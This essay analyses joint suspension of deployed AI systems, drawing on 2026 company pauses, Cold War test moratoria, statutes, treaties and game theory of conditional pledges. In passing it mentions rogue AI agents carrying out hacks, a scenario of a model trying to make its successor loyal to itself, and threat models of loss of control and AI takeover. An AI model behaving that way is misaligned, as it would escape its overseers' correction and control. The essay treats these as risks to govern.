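Anthropic had resumed most of the reinforcement learning by the time it disclosed the pause, so the pause had probably begun before OpenAI announced its own. OpenAI's example may have encouraged Anthropic to talk about its pause, but the pause looks more like a response to the same kind of trouble. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that some people in the industry credited the employees' *Pacing the Frontier* letter. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

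Anthropic's next big halt came in November, two months after OpenAI's pause. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed the initial training of its next model until at least January, and that Amodei stressed that no security incident had prompted the decision. OpenAI's leaders responded the same day with their proposal for shared limits but did not announce a halt of their own.

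The November delay is awkward for Mowshowitz, who had promised to admit error publicly if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. A delay into January may well qualify. The delay suggests that a company with a conditional policy can still go first, although all of Anthropic's existing products kept running.

### Osgood's small steps

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood argued that one superpower could begin to reverse the Cold War arms race by making a series of small unilateral concessions. He called the method graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction, or GRIT.

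A government using GRIT announces a concession in advance, sets a date for it, and explains that it is part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension. It invites its rival to reciprocate but makes the concession on schedule whether or not the rival does. The concession should be easy to check and too small to leave the country open to attack, and Osgood wanted each side to keep its nuclear deterrent throughout. If the rival reciprocates, the next concession can be larger. If the rival takes advantage, the government resists that move and then returns to offering concessions. It continues for some time even without a response, because a suspicious rival may think the first concession is a trick.

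Under GRIT, unlike a conditional pledge, the first step is unconditional and only the size of later steps depends on the rival. The two-firm example shows why small steps help. Suppose A stops alone for a month, loses 7, and restarts if B hasn't followed. If B does follow, both stay off for another year and A gains 2 a month, or 24 in all. Going first is worthwhile for A if the chance that B follows is above 7/24, or about 29 per cent. With a halt of one week, A loses only about 1.75, and the necessary chance falls to about 7 per cent. But a smaller loss is also weaker evidence of sincerity, so B may be less likely to follow.

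The usual example of success is President Kennedy's announcement in June 1963 that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Within two months, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning such tests. Kennedy also announced new test-ban talks in the same speech, so it is hard to know how much the pledge itself achieved.

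### The Soviet test moratorium

The Soviet moratorium of 1985 is a harder case for stopping first. On August 6, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests until the end of the year and offered to extend the halt if the United States joined. The United States did not join, though both superpowers had observed the moratorium of 1958 to 1961. The Reagan administration answered that the Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of tests, and that the United States could not adequately verify a ban and needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and modern.

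Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times while the United States carried out more than twenty nuclear tests. In December 1986 the Soviet government warned that it would resume testing after the first American test of the new year. The United States carried out that test in early February 1987, and the Soviet Union resumed testing on February 26, after a pause of almost nineteen months.

The moratorium followed much of Osgood's advice. It was public and dated, seismologists could detect all but the smallest explosions, and Gorbachev persisted even though the United States did not reciprocate. But it repeated one large step, whereas Osgood had wanted a varied series of small ones. Its timing also made it look like a small sacrifice, since a country that has just finished its tests gives up little by stopping for a few months. The extensions made the sacrifice larger and therefore more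 convincing, but they did not change what the American government wanted. In terms of the two-firm example, Washington put the harm from testing below 5, so it preferred both sides testing to neither.

The gesture had more effect on people outside the administration. In July 1986 American seismologists, working with a private environmental group, set up monitoring stations near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, which weakened the objection about verification. In August the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest American tests if the Soviet Union also refrained, but it dropped the measure before the Reykjavik summit in October.

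Gorbachev halted nuclear tests again in October 1991, and this time other countries followed. France suspended its tests in April 1992, and that autumn the US Congress imposed a nine-month halt on American testing. The Cold War was over by then, and new warheads mattered much less to Washington. Gorbachev's nearly identical earlier move had failed when the United States still wanted to keep testing.

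This suggests that rivals are most likely to copy an AI company that stops first when they already worry about their own systems, can confirm the halt, and would lose little by joining it. They are more likely to exploit the halt when they think the danger is small and can quickly win over the company's customers. OpenAI ran little risk of this in 2026 because its products stayed on sale. Suspending a product would be riskier than stopping nuclear tests because a company might not get its customers back, whereas the Soviet Union still had its whole arsenal when it resumed testing. A developer that wanted to follow Osgood could start by suspending one product for a week, having an outsider confirm that it was off, and announcing the restart on the day it happened.

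## The case for binding the parties by law or treaty

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its pledge to pause, and it could rewrite a conditional pledge just as easily. People who trust only law or treaty therefore want promises that a company's leaders cannot change alone.

Company leaders can see the freedom to rewrite a policy as a strength. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei warned that a fixed list of safety requirements could use up 95 per cent of a company's compliance effort on points that turn out to matter little, and still miss some of the largest dangers. A company can correct its policy much more easily than a legislature can correct a law. But a rival deciding whether to switch off a profitable product needs a promise that is hard to change. Anthropic's latest voluntary measures, which include a 14-day wait before the company uses a new frontier model to improve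 later ones, don't offer one. Amodei calls them experiments, not permanent commitments, as Parekh notes in *AI* (2026).

### What a statute adds

A statute can make it unprofitable to keep a dangerous system running. In the earlier example of two firms, each gained 7 a month by running its system, whatever the other did. A fine with an expected cost above 7 a month would make stopping the better choice for each firm, even if it expected the other to cheat. If inspectors had a one-in-four chance of catching a violation in any month, the fine for that month would have to exceed 28.

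A statute also gives inspectors a right to enter that the company cannot withdraw. Amodei compares his proposed outside evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires them, and that the threat of heavy fines makes their work effective. He asks who would pay evaluators who were there only at a company's invitation. He expects that evaluators who earned far less than the staff around them would soon apply for jobs at the company. He thinks they would more likely resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company's fraud was exposed.

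Statutory duties also survive a change of management. A new chief executive inherits them and cannot repeal them, although a legislature can.

California's 2025 law on large AI developers would only partly bind a company to a suspension pledge. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, pointed out that developers would face monetary penalties for breaking the commitments in their published safety frameworks. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million, the level above which the law's main duties apply. A developer may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state could therefore fine a company that broke a suspension pledge in its framework, but probably not one that deleted the pledge first.

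### Proposals for a federal law

Amodei's June essay contains his clearest support for a power to stop systems already in use. He wants Congress to regulate frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft, and writes that a model's release "should be blocked or reversed" if it is not safe enough. Reversing a release means taking the model away from people who already have it. The comparison with aircraft supports this reading, because the FAA can ground aircraft already in service. It grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes and lifted the order in November 2020.

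The essay's list of specific proposals is weaker, asking for a government power to "block or deter" deployment. Anthropic's accompanying summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, uses the same words. Deterrence would come from civil penalties that are tied to a developer's global revenue and increase with repeated violations. A large enough penalty might persuade a company to withdraw a running model, but an order to withdraw it would be more direct.

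The rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and only if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The government could act on four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse.

By November, Amodei was arguing that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves as a complete solution, because a single defector could put the public at risk. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what he wants in a federal law:

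1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block releases, internal training and internal deployment.
3. Companies would have to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees.
4. A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement.
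5. The law would moderate the rate at which capabilities advance across the industry.

The second principle covers a developer's own use of its models, which a ban on public access would miss. But blocking a release doesn't clearly include withdrawing a product that customers already have. A legislator who wanted the law to support suspension would do better to use the word "reversed", as Amodei did in June.

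Under the fourth principle, Amodei would go further if the law bound everyone. According to Parekh, he suggests a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build its successors, compared with the 14 days Anthropic adopted alone. Neither wait would require the company to take the model off sale.

Lotz reports that Amodei wants a federal law mainly to set minimum standards, which states could exceed in most areas. Amodei would also keep existing liability for harm, so a company could not escape a lawsuit just by showing it had obeyed the new rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but thinks liability alone cannot make companies safe because the incentives don't line up.

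Karpf's charge that Amodei wanted the public to trust the industry to regulate itself now looks overstated. His article came out before the November essay, but Amodei had already asked for binding rules in June. Karpf's worry that AI companies will shape the rules to suit themselves is harder to dismiss. He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would make rivals adopt practices Anthropic already has. The revenue and spending thresholds would spare small competitors, which weakens this argument a little. A legislature could weaken it further by setting the tests and thresholds itself rather than relying on a company's draft.

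### A suspension by government order

The US government has already caused one suspension of deployed systems. In June 2026, citing national security, it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both for all customers (DiMolfetta, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, 2026). Kelley and DiMolfetta reported on July 1 that the Commerce Department had allowed the models to return (*US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, 2026).

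The models were off for about two and a half weeks, which shows that a government with the legal power can get a popular system switched off quickly. But the order applied only to one company's products, so customers could switch to its rivals. Export law is also a poor substitute for a safety law because it controls who may receive a product, not whether the product is safe to run.

### The problem of speed

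New legislation may take too long. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while more modest ones, close to existing industry practice, had become law. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to act on AI, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass.

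Even some state legislators who sponsored AI laws want the companies to make an agreement in the meantime. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), from New York, Illinois and California, called on the leading developers to negotiate a joint pacing framework that outsiders could verify. They said that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, and that the framework should not replace legislation. They asked for slower development and did not mention switching off existing products. Such an agreement would have to comply with competition law.

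### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on September 29, 2026, creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) reports that the signatories left open the possibility of turning the accord into law later.

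The accord does not appear to require companies to stop a system. A company could set up the controls, pass the audits and brief its board without switching anything off. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord could still help a later suspension agreement, because an auditor already working inside a company could check whether its systems are off.

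### Three tools for a treaty

An American statute cannot make a Chinese developer switch off its systems in China. That would require an agreement between the two governments, and treaty law already has ways to make one state's duties depend on another's conduct.

A treaty can be written to take effect only after certain named states have joined, so that no state has to stop before the others. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 shows the danger of naming too many. It requires ratification by 44 listed states, and thirty years later it is still not in force. The United States and China are among those that have signed but not ratified it. If an AI suspension treaty named only those two, fewer states could block it, but it would leave out developers in other countries.

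If one party breaks the treaty, the others may be able to suspend their own duties. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this after a "material breach", which includes violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. Secretly running a banned model would surely qualify, while a late report to inspectors probably would not. If the treaty has only two parties, the injured state can suspend all or part of it. If there are more, a state can suspend its own duties towards everyone if the breach radically changes the position of every party. A joint suspension of AI systems plausibly meets that test, since a system left running in one state can draw users from all the others. The United States never ratified the convention but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

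The convention requires three months' notice before a state acts on a breach, except in cases of special urgency. In the two-firm example, if one firm cheated for those three months, the other would need ten and a half months of honest joint suspension to recover its loss. A treaty on AI should therefore set a shorter notice period, which Article 60 permits.

A withdrawal clause lets a state leave a treaty after giving notice, even if nobody has cheated. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons requires three months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events that led the state to leave. Notice gives the other parties time to respond, but they have less time if the treaty suspends deployed systems than if it bans training new ones. A state that leaves a training ban still needs time to train a large model, whereas a state that leaves a suspension could have its old systems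 running within hours of the notice period ending.

In 2019, the United States accused Russia of a material breach of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, suspended its own duties under the treaty, and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia denied the breach and suspended its duties too. No neutral body had the authority to settle who was right. To avoid a similar dispute, an AI treaty would need an agreed way to establish whether a system was running.

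### Two draft treaties

In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, published a full draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, restrict dangerous research and track AI chips. That threshold is a tenth of the level at which Anthropic's proposed rules would begin. The researchers accept that the treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

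All three tools suit this plan because it makes little sense unless both leading countries join, a secret training run would be a material breach, and a departing state would need time to train a forbidden model. But the plan is meant to preserve access to current AI applications that are safe. Its main prohibitions are on training and research, so the treaty would leave most deployed systems running.

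In 2025, Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a "conditional AI safety treaty". Developers of models above a set computing-power threshold would have to undergo audits, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable. Unlike a suspension pledge, the treaty would make a pause depend on the level of danger, not on whether a rival had stopped, though it would also bind rivals that joined. Like the institute's draft, it targets development. To cover deployed systems, it would have to give the network the power to order a running model withdrawn, and specify whether that included military and other internal use.

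### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments were far from either treaty in late 2026. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. After Xi's state visit in September 2026, the White House announced steps towards an incident hotline with China and further cooperation, which Amodei welcomed. The governments could one day use a hotline to pass on news that triggers a suspension, but neither has promised to suspend anything in response to a call.

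Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and the Chinese account included a call for AI to remain under human control. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Neither country had publicly accepted a duty to switch off a deployed system.

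### States break treaties too

Sceptics reply that a treaty is only a more formal promise. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1970s and secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for most of the next two decades, and no court could have made it comply by imposing fines.

Supporters of treaties accept that states sometimes break them, but argue that a breach gives the other parties a legal right to suspend their own duties and damages the violator's credibility in later negotiations. Negotiators can also agree on penalties in advance, as they did with the arrangement for restoring sanctions on Iran. When a company rewrites a voluntary policy, its rivals usually have no legal claim.

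The penalty for violating a treaty depends on detection. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet government faced few consequences for its violations while they stayed hidden. The INF Treaty had inspections for its first thirteen years, and American intelligence later detected the missile that led the United States to accuse Russia of a violation. But the American withdrawal freed Russia to deploy such missiles openly, which it may have wanted. The threat to restart suspended AI systems would have the same weakness against a government that preferred to have everyone's systems running. It would work best against a government that feared its rival's systems and could not keep its own running in secret.

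## The case against joint suspension

Some critics oppose joint suspension no matter how firmly a contract or treaty binds the parties, because they think AI companies would do more harm by stopping together than by continuing. Most of these critics were responding to calls to slow the development of new models, so their arguments don't always apply to systems already in use.

### How long a six-month lead lasts

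David Sacks, who was the White House's AI "czar" until March 2026 and still advises President Trump on technology, argues that a slowdown lets adversaries who are less worried about safety catch up. Berkowitz reports that Sacks spent September 12 promoting this argument, as the heads of the leading labs endorsed a slower pace. Qi (2026) reports in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said days later that the United States would lose its edge over China if there were a moratorium.

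Amodei concedes much of this. In the September essay, which Berkowitz quotes, he wrote that democracies can slow down only by the size of American companies' lead. If they slow down by more than that, he expects projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party to "pull ahead" and create a significant risk to national security.

Suppose the lead is six months, so that the best Chinese models today match the best American ones of six months ago, and Chinese developers keep up their pace. If American companies stopped all development, the lead would be gone in six months. If they worked at half speed, Chinese developers would gain half a month on them every month, and the lead would last a year. In general, a lead of *L* months lasts

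*L* / (1 − *r*) months

if the leaders continue at a fraction *r* of their old speed. At three-quarters speed, a six-month lead lasts two years, so Amodei's concession leaves much more room for pacing than for a halt.

If every American company suspended its deployed systems, the best Chinese model would become the best one on sale that same day, however long the American lead had been. The companies might keep their lead in research, because they could continue training new models. But if the suspension also covered internal use, their engineers would have to work without AI. If that halved their speed, the six-month lead would again run out in a year.

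If a company with a six-month lead over Chinese products rolls back to a version four months older than its newest, it is still two months ahead, and it loses that lead after two months on the older version. Chinese products draw level when the months it goes back and the months it stays there add up to six.

All these calculations assume that Chinese developers' speed doesn't depend on what American companies do, but it probably does. Developers can train a model on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation. In September, three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said many AI companies use the technique, according to Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*.

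AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that an American slowdown would slow China too, because China would have less to distil and steal. The argument is stronger for a suspension, since nobody can query a model that is switched off. If Chinese progress fell to three-quarters of its old speed, American companies could stop all development for eight months (6 / 0.75) before losing a six-month lead. But customers who moved to Chinese products would bring money and data with them. The essay *America First* also predicts that coordination among American labs would slow foreign open models, but describes this as speculation.

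How much a six-month lead matters is also unclear. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities the lead is in, and how a small advantage in a model becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If he is right, a suspension of a few weeks would do little harm to American security. The China argument is much stronger against a long American suspension, particularly one meant to last as long as the lead, because nobody can measure the lead precisely. If the lead were four months rather than six, a six-month halt in development would leave American companies two months behind.

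The other answer is to include China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that most people who discuss pausing AI want a mutual pause. The campaign group Pause AI asks for a treaty that China would sign. Such a treaty would have to bind every major developer. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, warned in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) that almost as much risk would remain if even one of them defected.

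### How Chinese officials and researchers replied

China's first official reply to Amodei's plan was hostile. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, though the ministry also said all parties should work together. The Commerce Ministry called Amodei's essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

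Amodei asked for a slowdown, but he also wanted Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. He predicted that this would significantly widen America's lead over the next three to five years. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quoted that prediction to Chinese readers. Amodei saw the two requests as compatible because a longer lead gives democracies more time to slow down alone.

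Chinese critics see a contradiction in Amodei's position. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told the state-run Global Times that Amodei admits he needs China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, asked what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to computing power. By holding China back, chip controls may give the United States time to slow down, but they may also make a joint suspension with China harder to negotiate.

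A state newspaper chose Xiang and Xiao, so their comments are better evidence of the official line than of the range of Chinese opinion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) criticises an earlier Anthropic proposal in more detail. Its authors doubt that anyone could verify a pause, because companies can train models covertly in private data centres. They expect models to go through several generations while governments negotiate, and they think no state is inclined to restrict itself voluntarily. The first two objections apply mainly to training, because a public service is easier to monitor and a pledge could cover whatever systems each party was running on an agreed date.

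At least one Chinese engineer feels the same pressure as his American counterparts. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in September that other companies' models would advance even if he slacked off or sabotaged his company's training, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race" (translated in Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). Anthropic gives much the same reason for not stopping alone. But Liu doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI and wants the most advanced AI to be open and cheap, so he might not welcome a suspension on their terms.

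Leicht's co-author, Scott Singer, thinks Beijing's position may well change as Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. Amodei's plan did not offer to switch off named systems on both sides, so the Chinese replies don't show how Beijing would answer such an offer.

### Certain costs and uncertain dangers

Switching off a widely used system hurts people immediately. A clinic loses the tool that writes up its notes and a small firm loses the agent that maintains its software, while the accident the suspension was meant to prevent might never have happened.

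A joint suspension is worse for users than a lone one because it leaves them no comparable model to switch to. When Anthropic withdrew two models after the government's order in June 2026, it argued, according to Fudan University, that the capability that worried officials was widely available elsewhere, including in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Customers could presumably move much of their ordinary work to those other models too.

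Suppose a one-month joint suspension would cost users $12 billion in lost work, and the suspect systems could cause a $300 billion accident. (Amodei's forecast for a future swarm of agents was on that scale.) Suppose also that the suspension completely removes the danger while it lasts.

| Chance of the accident that month | Expected harm avoided | Cost of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.3 billion | $12 billion |
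| 1% | $3 billion | $12 billion |
| 4% | $12 billion | $12 billion |
| 10% | $30 billion | $12 billion |

On these figures, the suspension is worthwhile only if the chance of an accident is above 4 per cent. People disagree so widely about that probability that it usually determines whether they think a suspension is worthwhile. Economists could roughly estimate the cost of stopping from past outages and what customers pay, but they have no such record for a catastrophic accident.

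Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fear of AI "is becoming a panic". At the other extreme, AI Futures Project describes a future in which even a strict regulator would let each of three leading companies run an average risk of irreversible AI takeover of about 1 per cent a month, a figure it offers only as an example. A takeover would be far worse than a $300 billion accident, and if the loss were a hundred times larger, the break-even probability would fall from 4 per cent to 0.04 per cent.

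Supporters of suspension can reply that it does more than postpone the danger. At a 1 per cent risk, stopping for a month costs $12 billion and avoids only $3 billion of expected harm. But suppose engineers used the month to repair a fault, which halved the risk for the following year. That would save another $1.5 billion a month, or $18 billion over the year, giving the suspension a net benefit of $9 billion. The companies can't count this saving if they could have made the same repair with the systems running.

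They can also reduce the disruption by stopping less. If a company catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself, AI Futures Project proposes that the company "un-deploy" that model until the company has good safeguards. Other models could stay on. The group's simplest proposal for the whole industry would keep every product running. It would require companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. Customers would not be affected, but the rule would not protect anyone from a dangerous system already in use.

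A long suspension could also hurt people who never use AI. According to Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, investment in AI may reach 2.5 per cent of US economic output in 2027. Companies would probably not cancel much of that spending over a single month's suspension, but they might build less if they expected one every year.

### Who gains from a joint stop

Sacks also suspects the leading companies of using safety to protect their position. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the two companies to "agree not to build it" if they didn't want superintelligence. He objected to their asking for relief from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and wanted product liability, rather than a government approval process, to discipline them. He then dared them to slow down voluntarily, writing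 that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture."

Anthropic's timing has fed these suspicions. The company filed confidentially for a stock market listing on June 1, 2026, a week after investors valued it at $965 billion. It published its call for a coordinated slowdown or pause on June 4 and released two new models on June 9. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) remarked that Amodei was very concerned about the danger but not concerned enough to delay the listing. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) also complained that the companies calling for a slowdown were still accelerating their own work.

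The market leaders would lose the most revenue in a joint suspension, but they could still benefit if it outlasted their smaller rivals' savings. If every company went three months without income from AI, Google could rely on advertising, but a start-up with enough cash for two months would close, and the survivors could take its customers when they restarted. The leaders could also draft the trigger so that it applied to a competitor's model but not to their own.

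In his November essay, Amodei replied that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. In an earlier interview, *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he said that he faced opposition from "many trillions of dollars of capital" because even a slight slowdown was not in investors' interest. AI shares fell after the September calls for a slowdown. This is some evidence for his view, because shares would not be expected to fall if investors thought the companies were forming a profitable cartel.

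The companies have also partly met Sacks's challenge, though not for deployed systems. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some training that autumn, but neither offered to switch off a product.

Sacks's two arguments are in tension. If slowing down lets China catch up, he shouldn't want the companies to slow down voluntarily either, unless he is confident they will refuse.

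Opponents of a slowdown have interests of their own. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the technology industry has promoted the idea of a race with China in order to win military partnerships and lighter regulation. Suspicion of either side is a good reason to read the terms of a pledge closely, but it isn't evidence of how dangerous the systems are.

### A power that others could misuse

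Anyone who could stop all the leading AI systems at once would hold a great deal of power. A government might use it to punish a company it disliked, or to cut off a source of information before an election. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, which argues for slowing down, concedes that some group of people would gain a collective way to steer part of the world's future, and that there are reasons to worry about this.

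The US government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 makes the worry more concrete. The Fudan researchers write that the company refused to drop contract terms barring the military from using its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, the president directed federal agencies to suspend their use of Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk.

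The June export order came less than four months later. Officials may have had sound security reasons for it, but their administration was already in open dispute with the company. The Fudan researchers joked that perhaps Trump and his Commerce Secretary had read Anthropic's pause proposal closely and decided to act on it.

An enemy might also try to trigger a suspension by deceit. For example, a state preparing a cyberattack could fake evidence of a rogue model so that its target would switch off the AI systems that detect intruders.

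Part of the answer is that companies can already shut down their own systems, as Anthropic's withdrawal of its two models showed. A conditional pledge doesn't need a master switch, because each company can keep control of its own systems. The new danger is that a single false alarm could make every company suspend its systems at once.

The parties can make false alarms less likely by requiring several outside bodies to agree before a suspension. Suppose there are five bodies, and an enemy has a 2 per cent chance each year of deceiving or corrupting each one. If any one body could call a suspension, the chance of a false one would be nearly 10 per cent a year (1 − 0.98⁵). If three had to agree, it would be below 1 in 10,000. The lower figure holds only if the enemy must fool each body separately, and one good forgery might fool them all. Waiting for three bodies to agree would also delay the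 response to a real emergency.

AI Futures Project warns that officials could more easily abuse a system that judges each company's risk than a limit on computing power that applies equally to every leading company. A suspension pledge could likewise cover every system above the same test score. It could also expire on a fixed date unless the parties renewed it, so that nobody could keep the systems off indefinitely by refusing to declare the danger over.

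## Whether "I will if you will" gets anyone to act

A conditional pledge may never lead to a suspension. Suppose company A promises to stop if company B stops, and B makes the same promise to A. Both keep their word if they both stop, but also if they both carry on, and nothing in the wording favours either result.

Some pairs of promises can't both be kept. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, so each price would have to be $50 below the other. The paper's remedy is to make a promise depend on what the other side has promised, not on what it ends up doing. With "I will stop if you have signed this pledge", it is clear who must stop as soon as the signatures are in, whereas "I will stop if you stop" may leave that unclear.

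### Ways to break the circle

One solution is a clearing agent. Each company tells a neutral agent how many others must stop before it will. The agent finds the largest group whose conditions all hold together and gives every member the same date. Reischmann (2015), in *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, tested a rule of this kind. If company *i* asks for *m*ᵢ others, the size of the group is

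*K* = the largest *k* for which at least *k* companies have *m*ᵢ < *k*

and every company with *m*ᵢ below *K* takes part.

For example, suppose that A, B and C each ask for two others, D asks for four, and E refuses to stop at all. Three companies asked for fewer than three others, so *K* is 3. A, B and C stop, and D and E carry on. If E changed its answer to four, all five would stop. If there were only two companies and each asked for one other, their conditions would be met whether both stopped or both carried on. The agent always picks the outcome in which more companies stop, so both would stop.

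A simpler pledge takes effect for all signatories once a minimum number of parties have signed. Parties sign before suspending their systems, so nobody has to wait for anyone else to suspend first.

Conditional promises can also avoid a deadlock if each is a computer program that can read the other. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) proposed a program that cooperates only if the other player's program has exactly the same text as its own. Two copies of this program therefore cooperate, and neither has to wait for the other to move.

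### What a company risks by signing

In the earlier example of two firms, each gets −2 a month if both run their systems and 0 if both stop. A firm that runs alone gets 7, and a firm that stops alone gets −9. Suppose a pledge binds A and B only if both have signed, and somebody can enforce it. A's payoffs are then:

| | B signs | B refuses and keeps running | B refuses but stops anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
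| **A signs** | 0 | −2 | 7 |
| **A refuses** | −2 | −2 | 7 |

Signing never leaves A worse off, and it leaves A better off if B signs too. The enforcement matters because without it A could stop while B did not, and get −9. The wording matters too, because if A had promised to stop whenever B stopped, whether or not B had signed, A would get 0 instead of 7 in the last column.

The guarantee can fail when some companies stay outside the pledge. If there is a third company, C, with the same earnings and harms, each company gets 10 − 18 = −8 when all three run their systems. If A and B stop and C doesn't, A and B each suffer 6 from C's system and lose 3 in business to C, for a total of −9. C gains the business they both lose and gets 10 + 6 − 6 = 10. A pledge that took effect with two signatures would therefore leave A and B slightly worse off than if nobody had signed, and C would get 10 by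 staying out but 0 by signing and stopping too. If the pledge needs all three signatures, C gets 0 by signing and −8 by refusing, so it has a good reason to sign.

### Two theorems about conditional promises

Tennenholtz's program makes stopping stable even if the two firms meet only once. If both submit it, both stop and get 0. If B submits anything else, A's program detects the difference and keeps A's system running, so B can get at most −2. Neither firm gains by switching to another program.

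Tennenholtz proved a more general result for games with any number of players. Programs of this kind can stabilize any outcome that the players could reach by choosing independently, provided that each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others did their worst. In the two-firm example that minimum is −2, because the worst B can do to A is to keep running.

Kalai and colleagues extended the result, mainly for two players, to outcomes that need a shared lottery, and let each player decline to make any commitment. One of their examples is a divorce in which each spouse can hire a flexible lawyer, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer and fights everyone else. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, for the same reason that signing the enforced pledge is never worse for A. Economists call such results folk theorems, after an older one about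 games repeated many times, in which players cooperate because they fear later punishment. Here the commitments sustain cooperation in a single round.

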